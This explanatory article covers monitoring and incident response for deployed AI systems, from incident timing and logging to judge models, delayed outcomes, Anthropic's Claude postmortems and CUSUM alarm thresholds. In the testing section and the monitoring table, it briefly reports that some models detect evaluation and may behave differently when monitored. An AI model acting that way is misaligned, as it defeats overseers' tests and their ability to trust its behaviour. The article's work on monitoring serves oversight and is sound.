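# Real-time monitoring and incident response for deployed AI systems

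## The stages of an incident and the times between them

Real-time monitoring of an AI system means measuring what the system does while people are using it. Incident response starts when those measurements, or a complaint, show that something has gone wrong, and it involves limiting the damage, finding the cause and restoring normal service. Both practices are older than modern AI. Engineers have long monitored servers for crashes and slow replies, and much of their method carries over to AI systems. But a fast reply is weaker evidence that an AI system is working, because the reply can be wrong.

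An incident is an event in which a deployed AI system fails, degrades or causes harm, and someone must act.

### The system around the model

The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an AI system as any machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. The trained model is only one part of that system. For example, an online pharmacy might have an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. A language model writes the answers, running on rented servers with a system prompt (standing instructions that the pharmacy's engineers wrote and customers never see). A search tool fetches the relevant medicine leaflet, a filter blocks replies that the pharmacy forbids, and customers type in questions that the pharmacy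 does not choose. A fault in any of these can make the answers worse even if the model has not changed since it passed its tests.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) also points out that operators have a great deal to monitor, including servers, processors, tools, classifiers and users. The model may change too, and practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to keep up with rapid releases from their vendors.

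Testing before release catches some of these faults, but it takes place mostly in controlled settings and cannot reproduce the variety of what real users do. The same input can also produce different outputs, so one good answer doesn't guarantee the next. Rao and colleagues add that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. Tests can also miss rare faults. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations would miss the fault about nine times in ten (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90). At 50,000 conversations a day, customers would encounter it about five times daily.

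Testing is still necessary because a monitor detects a fault only after it has begun to occur, often while a customer is using the system.

Faults affect the people relying on the system in different ways. The service may stop, as when the servers go down and customers see an error page. Its quality may fall, for example when the search tool returns outdated leaflets and the answers become vague. Or the system may do something harmful, such as telling a parent to give a small child the adult dose. One kind of fault can lead to another. Poor quality becomes harm when somebody acts on a wrong answer, and an operator who switches the assistant off to prevent harm causes an outage. An operator judged only on outages therefore has a reason to leave a harmful system running.

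Incidents can also be sorted by cause. NIST plans one line of guidance for cyberattacks on AI systems and another for misuse and malfunction that lead to harm, according to its workshop slides *AI Incident Management*. That division makes sense for writing guidance, since attacks call for security specialists. It is less useful in the first minutes of an incident, when the operator can usually see the effect but not yet the cause.

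### What NIST suggests, and what practitioners lack

NIST publishes a playbook alongside its framework, with suggested actions for each part. Measure 2.6, on safety, in the *Measure* chapter, bears most directly on incidents. NIST suggests that operators monitor performance in real time so that they can respond quickly once they detect an incident. It also suggests that they collect safety statistics, such as out-of-range performance, incident response times, system downtime and injuries. NIST expects that affected communities may want to see these figures, or that people overseeing the system may require them. It also recommends that operators write down their incident response plans and practise them.

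The remaining, more ambitious suggestion is that operators seek to widen the range of conditions under which the system fails safely, by modifying it in response to tests in production and real events. For example, if the leaflet search breaks and the pharmacy's assistant sends every dosing question to a human pharmacist, the assistant has failed safely. The range of safe failure can grow even if the operating range, meaning the inputs and conditions for which tests have shown the system to work acceptably, stays the same. To find the limits of safe failure, NIST suggests stress tests, trials that recreate past incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), and chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest behaves.

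NIST sets no acceptable detection time or maximum downtime. It asks operators to compare their measurements with the risk tolerances they have set. A single limit would hardly suit every system, since ten minutes of wrong doses can do far more harm than ten minutes of wrong film recommendations. But the lack of limits is a considerable drawback, because an operator who takes a week to notice a fault and records that time has still followed NIST's suggestion. The whole framework is also voluntary.

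NIST is also revising the framework (its page states that "a revised version is in progress"), and the playbook will change only after the framework does. No revised version had appeared by early December 2026, so the January 2023 text is still current. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these topics appears in the actions under Measure 2.6. It is not known what else NIST will change.

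More specific guidance on incidents is also still to come. NIST (2025) revised SP 800-61, its general guide to cybersecurity incidents, in April 2025. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a May meeting of more than 400 participants, describes a further update of that guide as future work, along with the question of which duties fall to developers, deployers and users. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that replaced "AI" under an executive order announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

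Rao and colleagues studied how far practice lags behind these suggestions, and NIST published their study in March 2026 as AI 800-4. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 attendees. These figures add up to 216, although the study also gives a total of over 250. The team also expanded a literature review from 23 papers to 87. A paper qualified if it contained a real case of monitoring or advanced the methods for measuring AI systems in use. The team then sorted the workshop comments and the literature into six categories of monitoring.

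| Category | What the operator wants to know | A difficulty that attendees or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers to check against arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs lie scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Pop-up surveys may draw replies only from unhappy users |
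| Security | Can the system withstand attack and misuse? | A model may behave differently under monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system meet laws and policies? | Rules vary by place and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

Operational monitoring covers problems such as a crashed server, while wrong doses fall under functionality. Operational monitoring made up a relatively small share of both the workshop statements and the papers. Operators may think ordinary software engineering has mostly solved it, or the workshops may have drawn people with other concerns.

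The complaint that matters most for incidents is the lack of trusted guidelines and standards for monitoring methods and tools. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one attendee said. Others wanted agreed baselines, with thresholds of deviation that would trigger a review. One did not know what the plan was after a monitor flagged an anomaly. That seems to me the worst of these gaps, because an alarm saves no time if nobody knows how to act on it.

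 Attendees also asked who is responsible for fixing an incident in the first place.

This evidence is testimony, which supports the claim that practitioners lack standards they trust but does not show how often monitors actually miss faults. The organisers invited the participants in the two smaller workshops, took notes instead of recordings, and stopped collecting papers in June 2025. Rao and colleagues also cite a caution from the literature that usable methods may already exist in research that describes the problem in other terms. If so, part of the gap may be due to a failure to look outside AI.

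### One incident, minute by minute

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, though they may also apply to deployers. It has five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Measuring an incident requires finer detail than these stages, with a timestamp for each point at which the situation changes.

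Suppose at 09:00 a scheduled update to the pharmacy's leaflet database swaps the adult and child doses of several painkillers, and the assistant starts repeating the swapped figures. This is the onset, the moment the fault begins to affect the system's behaviour. At 09:42 an automatic check, which compares a sample of answers with a separate copy of the leaflets, raises an alarm. The engineer on call reads a few of the answers and at 09:55 takes the first containing action, sending out a setting that replaces all dosing advice with a message to ring the pharmacist.

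The setting takes time to reach every server, and some keep quoting wrong doses until 10:20. Containment follows at 10:20, when the fault stops doing harm even though its cause, the corrupted database, remains. The message about ringing the pharmacist is a fallback, the safer behaviour a system switches to when it cannot continue normally. By 14:00 the engineers have completed the repair by restoring the correct leaflets and turning dosing answers back on. The timestamps describe only the system. A customer who read a wrong dose at 10:15 could still act on it at noon, so the pharmacy has to warn such people separately.

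| Interval | Clock starts | Clock stops | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection time | Onset, 09:00 | Alarm, 09:42 | 42 |
| Response time | Alarm, 09:42 | First containing action, 09:55 | 13 |
| Mitigation time | Onset, 09:00 | Containment, 10:20 | 80 |
| Repair time | Onset, 09:00 | Cause removed and normal service back, 14:00 | 300 |

Response time ends when the engineer does something meant to contain the fault, not when she opens the alarm. It is unrelated to how fast the model answers requests. Three of the four times are measured from the onset, so they overlap and the sum of the last column is meaningless. Mitigation time consists of 42 minutes to detect the fault, 13 to respond and 25 for the containing action to take full effect. The repair is complete 220 minutes later.

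The breakdown shows where faster work would have helped. If five customers a minute asked about the affected painkillers, and every answer was wrong until containment, the assistant gave 400 wrong answers. Halving the detection time would have prevented 105 of them, and halving the response time about 32. Halving the 220 minutes between containment and repair would have prevented none, but it would have restored dosing advice almost two hours sooner.

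Downtime, the time during which nobody can use the service, was zero. The assistant answered all morning, so a dashboard that tracked only whether it was reachable would have shown no problem. But customers had degraded service, which still responds, but too slowly or with worse outputs than the operator promised. The degradation lasted the full 300 minutes, during which the assistant first gave wrong doses and then gave none.

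The onset is the hardest of the five timestamps to determine. Logs can record the times of the alarm and the engineer's action to the second, but someone has to reconstruct the onset afterwards, typically for the post-incident review, a written account of what happened, why, and what will change. If the reviewers discovered that the swapped doses had actually gone live at 06:00, the detection time would rise from 42 minutes to 222, the mitigation time to 260 and the repair time to 480, while the response time would stay at 13. If quality declines gradually, there may be no single moment of onset, and the operator has to choose a level below which the incident counts as having begun. That choice requires the kind of baseline the workshop attendees were asking for. A silent failure, one that triggers no alarm, is timed the same way, except that a complaint, an audit or visible harm marks the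 detection.

Published studies measure these times between different points, often under the same names. In the playbook, NIST suggests reporting "time to response" and "time to repair" without defining where either begins. The pharmacy's repair was complete 300 minutes after the onset, 258 after the alarm and 245 after the first containing action. An operator who measured from the alarm and counted the fallback as the repair could report 38 minutes. The common abbreviation MTTR is also ambiguous, because the R can stand for repair, recovery, resolution or response.

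The same caution applies to averages and percentiles over many incidents, which depend on how the people compiling them chose to time each incident. Starting the clock at the alarm especially favors operators with poor monitoring, because it leaves out the time they took to notice the problem. If the pharmacy had noticed the swapped doses a day later and then worked at the same pace, its repair time measured from the alarm would still have been 258 minutes.

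## What a live monitor collects and which faults it misses

An operator can reconstruct an incident only from what the system recorded at the time. A language-model service keeps most of that record in logs, with one timestamped entry per event. A trace links all the entries for the same request.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a father asks the pharmacy's AI assistant how much paracetamol to give a four-year-old. The service assigns his question a number, which appears in every later log entry about it, and a router sends the question to one of many servers. The operator can record something useful at each step.

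| Step | What the operator can record | A fault this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Question arrives | Time, request number, length of the conversation | A surge in traffic |
| Router picks a server | The server, its hardware and its configuration | One group of servers doing worse than the rest |
| Service assembles the prompt | Version of the system prompt, share of the model's text limit in use | Instructions cut off for lack of room |
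| Search tool runs | Success or failure, leaflet and edition returned | Failed searches, outdated leaflets |
| Model writes the answer | Model version, settings, errors, delay, length of the answer | Overloaded servers, a change in the model |
| Filter checks the answer | Pass or block, and the rule applied | A sudden rise in blocked answers |
| Customer reads the answer | Rating, complaint, repeated question | Answers that customers find useless or wrong |

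Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, recommends many of these records, along with the delay of the slowest 1% of replies and a check for personal data in the outputs. Bajaj also notes that the usual software alarms for errors, delays and availability show whether a reply came back but not whether it was good. On the morning of the swapped doses, every search succeeded and every reply arrived on time. The age of the leaflets, another of Bajaj's indicators, would have looked good because the faulty update was only minutes old.

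Traces are more useful once somebody knows there is a problem. If each trace includes the leaflet's edition, the engineers can see that all the wrong doses came from the 09:00 update and list the conversations in which customers received a wrong dose.

### Fixed questions for the live service

An operator can check the answers themselves by sending the live service questions whose answers it already knows. The pharmacy might ask 50 dosing questions every ten minutes and compare the replies with doses that a pharmacist has confirmed. These requests pass through the same router, search tool and filter as a customer's, so they can reveal faults that a test of the model alone would miss. If the 50 questions had included one about an affected painkiller, the alarm would have come by about 09:10 instead of 09:42, but otherwise this check would have found nothing.

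Fixed prompts can also show that a vendor has changed the model, which matters to a pharmacy that rents one. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to detect such changes. Before a model writes a token (a word or part of one), it calculates a probability for every candidate, and some vendors return the logarithms of the highest ones. These values fluctuate a little even between identical requests, so Chauvin and colleagues compared averages. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 live model services from ten providers, and compared each run of 24 replies with the 24 before it. They flagged a change only if the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

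They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per service per year of tracking. Of these, 34 were in models whose weights are public, where users might expect more stability. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, although one of those said it makes changes regularly. Hourly tracking would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a method that asks the model 100 benchmark algebra questions.

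With this inexpensive method, an operator cannot tell whether the outputs have become better or worse, or whether the vendor changed the model or only the hardware. The method also works only where the vendor returns the probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the services they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter did so. The method is best suited to triggering more expensive tests.

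### Scoring real conversations

Customers ask questions that no test author has thought of, so operators also score a sample of real conversations. Because people are too slow and expensive to read thousands a day, another language model, called a judge, usually does the scoring. The pharmacy would give the judge a conversation and a list of criteria, such as whether the answer gives the right dose and mentions the daily maximum.

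*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) puts the cost of scoring one item at $0.00156 with a strong judge and $0.000195 with a cheap one. Scoring the pharmacy's 50,000 daily conversations would therefore cost about $78 or $10 a day, respectively. Li's monitor uses the cheap judge to score everything and the strong judge to score a sample. In one experiment, Li lowered quality in a single topic, on a criterion that the cheap judge could not assess. Tracking each topic separately revealed the decline, but tracking the overall average never did, even when the strong judge scored 30% of the items. The pharmacy therefore has good reason to score conversations about painkillers separately from those about hay fever, although each additional score adds another chance of a false alarm.

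A judge is also limited by the information it is given. If it is given only the answer, a swapped dose reads as well as a correct one. Adding the leaflet that the search tool fetched would not help, because that leaflet contains the same error. The check that raised the alarm at 09:42 worked because it used a separate copy of the leaflet.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The best evidence about a prediction is what happened afterwards, but it can take a long time to arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives typical delays of several days for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and possibly years for clinical predictions. The pharmacy will usually never learn the outcome, because a parent who gave the wrong dose may never connect the child's illness with the assistant.

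An alarm that depends on outcomes can't detect a decline until those outcomes are known. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier that handled 300 cases a day while its quality declined. One alarm tracked the share of the classifier's positive predictions that proved right. It went off soon after the decline began when outcomes were known immediately, and several steps later when they took a week. When outcomes took a month, it never went off, partly because the simulation lasted only about 33 days, which left hardly any time for them to trigger it.

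Waiting for outcomes does not always make an accuracy figure reliable. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), the figure is merely out of date if the delay is unrelated to the prediction or the outcome, but it is biased if the model's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. For instance, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes a similar problem in hospitals. Clinicians treat the patients whom a model flags, and if the treatment prevents the predicted outcome, a correct warning looks like a false one.

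Breast screening in Britain shows how operators can work around the wait for outcomes by also testing a system on old cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's mammography system ran in the background at 12 National Health Service (NHS) sites between November 2023 and February 2024, without influencing anyone's care. The NHS screens women every three years, so a cancer that the system overlooks may surface only at the next visit. In an earlier part of the study, which used old mammograms, the team therefore followed women's records for 39 months.

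The team could not wait that long during the live trial, so they monitored the recall rate, the share of women whom the system would have called back for more tests. After about two weeks, the system's rate was 11.3% in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team had aimed for at most two percentage points above the human reader, so they made the system less sensitive. Its rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, against 4.7% for the human reader in both services, so the second service was still well above the target. The team had chosen the original setting using mammograms from around 2016. Since then, the sites had acquired newer machines and human readers had begun recalling fewer healthy women.

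The recall rate quickly revealed a system that flagged too many women, but it would have looked normal for a system that missed more cancers while flagging the usual number of women. In another mammography study, *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, 18 cancers that screening had missed were found a median of 239 days later. People can find such misses sooner by rechecking a random sample of the cases that a system has cleared. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes this for X-rays that no radiologist would otherwise see.

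### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic, August and September 2025

A chatbot's operator seldom learns for certain how an answer turned out, and users may notice a decline in quality before the operator does. Users of Anthropic's Claude models twice noticed a decline before the company did.

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first of three overlapping bugs began on 5 August 2025, when the router sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from ordinary variation in feedback.

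On 25 August a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips started corrupting some outputs. Thai or Chinese characters occasionally appeared in answers to English questions, and code contained obvious syntax errors. The third bug came with new code for choosing tokens, which Anthropic deployed on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). In December 2024 engineers had noticed that the service sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they had installed a workaround. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together.

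Then, on 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the router misdirected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to a wrong server during the incident. Some users were affected much more than others, because after one request went to a wrong server, the same user's next request was likely to go there too.

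Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, as complaints became more frequent and persistent. Engineers reversed the configuration that caused the corruption on 2 September and deployed a routing fix on 4 September. They withdrew the token-choosing code from the model Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and from Opus 3 on 12 September. They also withdrew it from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though they had not been able to reproduce the bug there.

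Anthropic's public status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs as resolved on 9 September. An update three days later added that the second bug also affected Opus 3. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September, when the routing fix had reached its own platforms and Google's cloud but not yet all of Amazon's. The routing bug's repair time was 30 days to the first deployment of the fix and more than 42 days to deployment on every platform.

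Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, its engineers made spot checks, and it released changes to small "canary" groups first. These tests might have caught the faults, but Anthropic found that its evaluations were too noisy, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. This is plausible, because at a misrouting rate of 0.8%, an average of fewer than one question in a 100-question test would go to a wrong server, and Claude might still answer it correctly. Anthropic also did not run its quality evaluations continuously on the production system, where the misrouting took place.

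The postmortem is less clear about why the canary releases failed. A canary group protects users only if the operator can measure that the answers that group receives have become worse, and here the measurements were inadequate. The 29 August change also did damage only because an older bug was already present.

Privacy controls then slowed the diagnosis. They limited when engineers could look at conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a bug. The examples they did have were confusing because each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. The token bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers. A record of which server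 produced each bad answer, set beside a list of recent changes, could have made the connection easier to see.

### Three product changes in Claude Code, March and April 2026

Seven months later, the models and servers were working properly, and the faults were in the product around them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline in quality to three changes.

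On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", which governs how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At the high setting, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. On 26 March it released code meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once when a user came back after an hour's break, to save costs and time. Because of a bug, the code deleted reasoning again at every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude increasingly forgot why it was doing things. On 16 April, alongside the new model Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more.

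Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March. It restored the higher effort on 7 April, fixed the deletion bug on 10 April and removed the length limits on 20 April. It published its explanation on 23 April.

The tests failed differently in each case. Before lowering the default effort, Anthropic had measured a slight loss of intelligence and a large gain in speed on most tasks, and it judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users minded the loss more than Anthropic expected. This also qualifies the company's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models, because Anthropic left the models unchanged but knowingly chose a default that made them somewhat less capable.

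The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which a short test would not include. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's thinking and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tried the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

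Anthropic tested the length limits internally for several weeks and saw no drop in any evaluation it ran. Engineers found a 3% drop in one evaluation only during the investigation, when they removed lines of the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of tests.

| Fault | Onset | Investigation of complaints began | Fix | Days from onset to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to wrong servers | 5 Aug 2025 | Late Aug | 4 Sept (first deployment) | 30 |
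| Corrupted outputs | 25 Aug 2025 | Late Aug | 2 Sept | 8 |
| Faulty choice of tokens | 25 or 26 Aug 2025 | Late Aug | 4 Sept (Haiku 3.5), 12 Sept (Opus 3) | 9 to 18 |
| Lower default effort | 4 Mar 2026 | Early Mar | 7 Apr | 34 |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | 26 Mar 2026 | Early Mar | 10 Apr | 15 |
| Length limits | 16 Apr 2026 | Early Mar | 20 Apr | 4 |

In 2026, the second and third faults began while engineers were investigating. They were looking for one cause of a general decline as new faults appeared, each affecting different users at different times.

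These accounts come from the company responsible, and outsiders were more critical of the second episode. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The article also quotes the head of the security firm TrustedSec as saying that his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 3%, which covers only the effect of the prompt change on one evaluation, and the article doesn't explain how TrustedSec calculated it. TrustedSec's example does show that a customer who tracks defects in its own work can have evidence of a decline independently of the vendor.

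### How many incidents are silent?

Both episodes fit the definition of a silent failure, since users' complaints revealed them and no alarm fired. Bajaj has tried to measure how often this happens, using a collection of 50 incidents. Of these, 36 come from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company postmortems and the press. The other 14 are composites that Bajaj constructed from anonymised patterns in companies, and the main count excludes them. Bajaj labelled each incident by type of failure, severity, reach and how it came to light. An incident counted as silent if no monitoring alert fired and an audit, a manual review or a complaint exposed the failure. Of the 36 public incidents, 19 (53%) were silent.

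The share of silent failures varied greatly by type. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, as expected, since crashes and long delays set off ordinary alarms. Of the 13 safety and compliance failures, such as invented legal citations, 8 were silent. All five "evaluation" failures were silent too, but Bajaj defines that type as a failure of the measurements themselves, so this result nearly follows from the definition. Without those five, the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%.

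The labels also deserve some caution. A second engineer classified 20 of the incidents by type of failure and agreed with Bajaj on all of them, but nobody else checked which incidents were silent. Bajaj applies that label loosely, describing silent failures as ones that take weeks to months to discover but including a change in GPT-4 that developers noticed after about a week. Bajaj also draws on the inquiry into the UK Post Office's Horizon system, accounting software from 1999 that few people would call AI.

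Even if every label were correct, 53% would not be a reliable rate for all AI systems, because of how incidents become public. An outage that engineers fix in ten minutes rarely leads to a court case, so the sample probably contains too few quick detections. It also contains no silent failures that remain undiscovered. Nobody knows which omission matters more. Bajaj argues that the finding isn't an artefact of the sources, since the infrastructure failures came to light quickly, as one would expect. That supports the labels but doesn't show whether the 36 incidents are typical. Even if they were a random sample, the range due to chance alone would be roughly 37% to 68%. A company's own incident records, like those that Microsoft's researchers have studied, are a better basis for a rate, though they too omit whatever the company never noticed.

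### What monitoring costs

The full text of a conversation is its most informative record, but at a pharmacy it includes people's illnesses and their children's ages. Rao and colleagues note that times and details can identify someone even without names. They report that some operators analyze aggregated patterns instead of individual conversations, while others keep the analysis inside the company behind further safeguards. The pharmacy could let the judge read each sampled conversation and store only the score, with a pharmacist opening the text only after an alarm or a complaint. It could also rely more on fixed test questions, which contain no customer data. Each of these protections makes diagnosis harder. Anthropic's engineers depended on users who were willing to submit their conversations, and those users may not be typical.

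Split logs cause a different kind of delay. The pharmacy's search tool, filter and website may each keep their own records, and the model's vendor keeps others that the pharmacy cannot see. To link the records they can access, operators pass the same request number through every component, synchronise the clocks, and record the version of everything involved. A shared list of changes to prompts, databases and servers lets them check what changed just before a decline began. A customer can do little about the vendor's part of the system except ask for notice of changes and run its own tests from outside.

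The judge's mistakes can also make a decline in accuracy look smaller than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the illustration of a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. At those rates, when 95% of the pharmacy's answers are correct, the judge passes 87% of them (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 ≈ 0.87). If the correct share falls ten points to 85%, the pass rate on the dashboard falls only six points, to 81%.

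Operators can correct for this if they know the two error rates:

true share correct = (pass rate − share of wrong answers passed) ÷ (share of correct answers passed − share of wrong answers passed)

For a pass rate of 81%, that gives (0.81 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.85. To learn the judge's error rates, pharmacists have to label a sample of answers that the judge has also scored. With only 100 correct and 100 wrong answers labelled, the formula of Lee and colleagues gives a range of about 77% to 95% for the true share of correct answers, however much traffic the judge scores. The fall in the pass rate from 87% to 81% is firmer evidence of a decline than the corrected figure, provided the judge has not changed.

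The judge model may well have changed, since it is usually rented too. Li suggests keeping a fixed set of answers with human scores and regularly having the current judge rescore them. The answers never change, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. In Li's tests, this method detected a new version of the judge in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, the method correctly attributed the shift to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

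*PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can come to agree less with human opinion when users start asking new kinds of questions. A fixed set of old answers cannot reveal this, so the pharmacists also need to label some recent conversations. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) adds that a model should never score its own work, and that a judge should not make the final decision when the stakes are high. The human labels can be wrong too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that their errors carry over into the estimates of the judge's accuracy. Two pharmacists who label the same answers independently will at least discover where they disagree.

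## How alarms trade detection speed against false alarms

Failure rates fluctuate even when nothing is wrong, so an operator has to decide how large a change should set off an alarm. A low threshold will often cause false alarms, but a very high one delays detection and leaves more customers exposed to the fault.

### A limit over a time window

A simple alarm goes off when the failure rate over a recent period exceeds a limit. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an alarm at Microsoft that raises a high-severity incident if more than 4% of a service's calls fail over 60 minutes. In the incident shown, the alert also listed the failures by type, which pointed straight to expired security keys as the cause.

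Suppose the pharmacy applies the same rule to its assistant's answers. It scores all 50,000 conversations a day, about 35 a minute, and 1% normally fail. If the failure rate jumps to 10%, the alarm goes off after about 20 minutes, when one third of the requests in the window have failed at 10% and the rest at 1%, for an average of 4%. If the fault lasts more than an hour, the alarm also stays on for about 40 minutes after the repair, while the old failures leave the window. If the failure rate rises only to 3%, the alarm goes off only by chance, however long the fault lasts.

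A five-minute window would catch the jump to 10% in under two minutes. But it holds only about 174 conversations, so seven failures are enough to exceed 4%. At the normal failure rate of 1%, chance alone produces seven or more in about one window in 500, or about four false alarms a week. The 60-minute window normally has about 21 failures and needs 84 to trigger an alarm, which practically never happens by chance.

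Quiet periods cause the same problem. In a night-time hour with 20 conversations, a single failure makes 5%, and the chance of at least one is 18%. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* (service-level objectives, the targets that an operator sets for its service) includes a warning about low traffic. Google's engineers judge an alarm rule by four measures:

- precision, the share of alarms that correspond to a significant event
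- recall, the share of significant events that set off an alarm
- detection time
- reset time, how long the alarm continues after the problem is over

According to Google's *How to alert on SLOs*, a team can't perfect every measure of alert quality without being overwhelmed by alerts. Google recommends combining several time windows and limits, so that a short window with a high limit can catch a sudden collapse and a long window with a low limit can catch a slow decline.

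### Adding up the evidence

The cumulative-sum method (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, has no window. It adds up the evidence for a fault one request at a time. In the standard form, which *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) describes, it works as follows:

1. The operator chooses two failure rates, the normal one and the one that the alarm should detect. Here they are 1% and 2%.
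2. For each scored request, the monitor calculates the log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how much more probable the result is at 2% than at 1%. A failure is twice as probable, so it counts as ln(2) = 0.693. A pass is slightly less probable, so it counts as ln(0.98 ÷ 0.99) = −0.0102.
3. The monitor adds this number to a running sum. Whenever the sum falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero, so a long good period cannot build up credit that would hide a later fault.
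4. The alarm goes off when the sum reaches a threshold.

With these numbers, about 68 passes cancel one failure. At a failure rate of 1%, there are 99 passes per failure, so the sum keeps returning to zero. At 2%, there are only 49, so the sum climbs.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) states that a threshold of ln(γ) guarantees an average of at least γ scored requests between false alarms. If the pharmacy accepts one false alarm per million scored requests, the threshold is ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8, equivalent to about 20 failures in quick succession.

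The average detection delay is then roughly the height that the sum has to climb divided by its speed:

delay in scored requests ≈ ln(γ) ÷ D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the results look before and after the onset. It equals the average evidence that each request adds once the fault has begun. If p₀ is the normal failure rate and p₁ the rate during the fault,

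D = p₁ × ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) + (1 − p₁) × ln((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀))

For a rise from 1% to 2%, D is about 0.0039, so detection takes about 3,500 scored requests. That is about 102 minutes if the pharmacy scores every conversation. Scoring one in ten would save about $70 a day with the strong judge but increase detection time to 17 hours.

| Failure rate during the fault (normally 1%) | Scored requests needed by CUSUM | Delay, every conversation scored | Delay, one in ten scored | Delay of the 4% rule over 60 minutes, every conversation scored |
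|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,530 | 102 minutes | 17 hours | Detected only by chance |
| 3% | 1,050 | 30 minutes | 5 hours | Detected only by chance |
| 5% | 335 | 10 minutes | 1.6 hours | 45 minutes |
| 10% | 96 | 3 minutes | 28 minutes | 20 minutes |

Each row assumes that the operator tuned CUSUM to exactly that failure rate, but a monitor tuned to a different rate can still detect failures quickly. For example, one tuned to 2% would detect a jump to 10% after about 230 requests, or seven minutes, which is much faster than the 60-minute window.

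Accepting more false alarms shortens the delay only slightly, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ. If the pharmacy tolerated ten times as many false alarms, or one per 100,000 requests, the delay would fall by only a sixth. Scoring ten times as many requests would cut it by nine tenths. A different rule would not help much either, because CUSUM has the smallest worst-case average delay of all rules with the same average time between false alarms, provided its assumptions hold.

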